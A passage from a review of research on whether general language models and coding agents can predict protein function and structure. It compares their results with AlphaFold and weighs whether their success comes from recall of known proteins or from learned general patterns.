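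If Gemini 4 Neon resembles Gemini 4 Carbon, which showed almost no sign of training on sequences in Tu's test, its result is harder to explain by such training. Similarly, the GPT-6 models that Tu tested could barely predict little-studied proteins. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-6 models designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding for five targets. A model may be able to use general rules about proteins, such as which amino acids favour helices, without having learned the detailed statistics of a protein family.

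Mungall and Joachimiak also checked whether models respond to the specific sequence they are given or only recognise its family. They made two altered versions of each enzyme, one with a change to an amino acid the enzyme needs to work and one with a similar change elsewhere as a decoy. Fable 5.2 classified only 3 of 58 enzymes as active after the first kind of change and all 58 after the second. Both versions still belonged to the same family, so the model was evidently using the particular amino acid.

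Other answers followed the protein database Swiss-Prot too closely. It labels two plant proteins, RLK902 and RKL1, as inactive kinases, but a laboratory experiment had shown that both can attach phosphate to themselves. All four models called them inactive. This resembles an imitated falsehood, because the answer matches what people have written but contradicts a measurement. For an enzyme called YrfG, the three newer models instead disagreed with the database, placing the key amino acid at position 16 rather than position 9. Evidence from related enzymes and two structural models strongly supports position 16.

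The models stated wrong answers as confidently as right ones. A biologist using them therefore has no equivalent of AlphaFold's confidence scores.

### Recall or reasoning

A general model could predict a protein's shape by remembering its structure, recognising its relatives or working out how the chain would fold. It is hard to tell which from accuracy alone. Ouyang's *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* describes a recent benchmark that put frontier models in the same situation as entrants to the early CASP contests. The models beat the best automated methods of the time, but those methods were far weaker than AlphaFold. If the benchmark used the original proteins, the models may also have seen the structures in training, since these have been public for decades.

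In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng and colleagues (2026) set a harder test with proteins from the 2024 CASP16 contest. They gave twelve coding agents (language models that can write and run programs) a limited time to predict the positions of all atoms. The agents could not use other neural networks, such as AlphaFold. They could search databases of sequences and structures in only one of the test's two versions.

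The researchers scored the results by GDT_TS, which is calculated by overlaying the predicted structure on the measured one and averaging the shares of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions. The best agent, which used Fable 5.2, scored 56.9 with the databases and 24.1 without them. Agents came near AlphaFold 3's accuracy when the databases contained a closely similar structure, but averaged less than half its score when a search found none.

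Much of the agents' success therefore came from finding a similar structure and adapting it, a method biologists used long before AlphaFold. The low score without databases also suggests that the models had not memorised many of these structures in enough detail to write them out, although the structures were available before the models came out.

The agents also had trouble judging their own work. They could score a structure with Rosetta, a widely used modelling program, or with a traditional formula for the forces between atoms, but these scores were barely better than chance at picking the better of two attempts by the same agent. Unlike AlphaFold in training, an agent that can only calculate physical energies has no record of past errors to learn from.

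In a December 2026 post, Ouyang tested whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could fold proteins as a human expert would, using stronger controls against memory, including checks for memorisation in the model's reasoning. He concluded that frontier models fold proteins by recall rather than reasoning. That matches the agents' poor results where no similar structure was available.

But recall can mean remembering a particular protein or remembering patterns shared by many proteins. Mungall and Joachimiak's twelve proteins had no close match among earlier structures, and Tu's 56 newest proteins had no close relative even among known sequences, so remembering a particular protein cannot explain success on either set. Shared patterns can explain it, and ESM-2 appears to find contacts this way. AlphaFold also depends heavily on learned patterns, as its failures with fold-switching proteins show, so recall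 alone does not distinguish general language models from programs trained on structures.

*RumiFold* allows a more direct comparison by training a general chat model on protein structures. The model processes each protein several times and learns to predict the structure from its own internal states. It is about as accurate as SimpleFold, a program built only for structure prediction. The training also organised the model's internal states around what proteins do, and altering those states changed its predictions of function.

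*Calpha* (2026) likewise adds a structure-trained part to a general language model, and compares it with a program that retrieves the most similar structure from the training data. Retrieval alone reached a TM-score of 0.844 on one test set. Whatever a model's training objective, a high score on that set would therefore be weak evidence that it had learned to predict the structures of proteins it had not seen.
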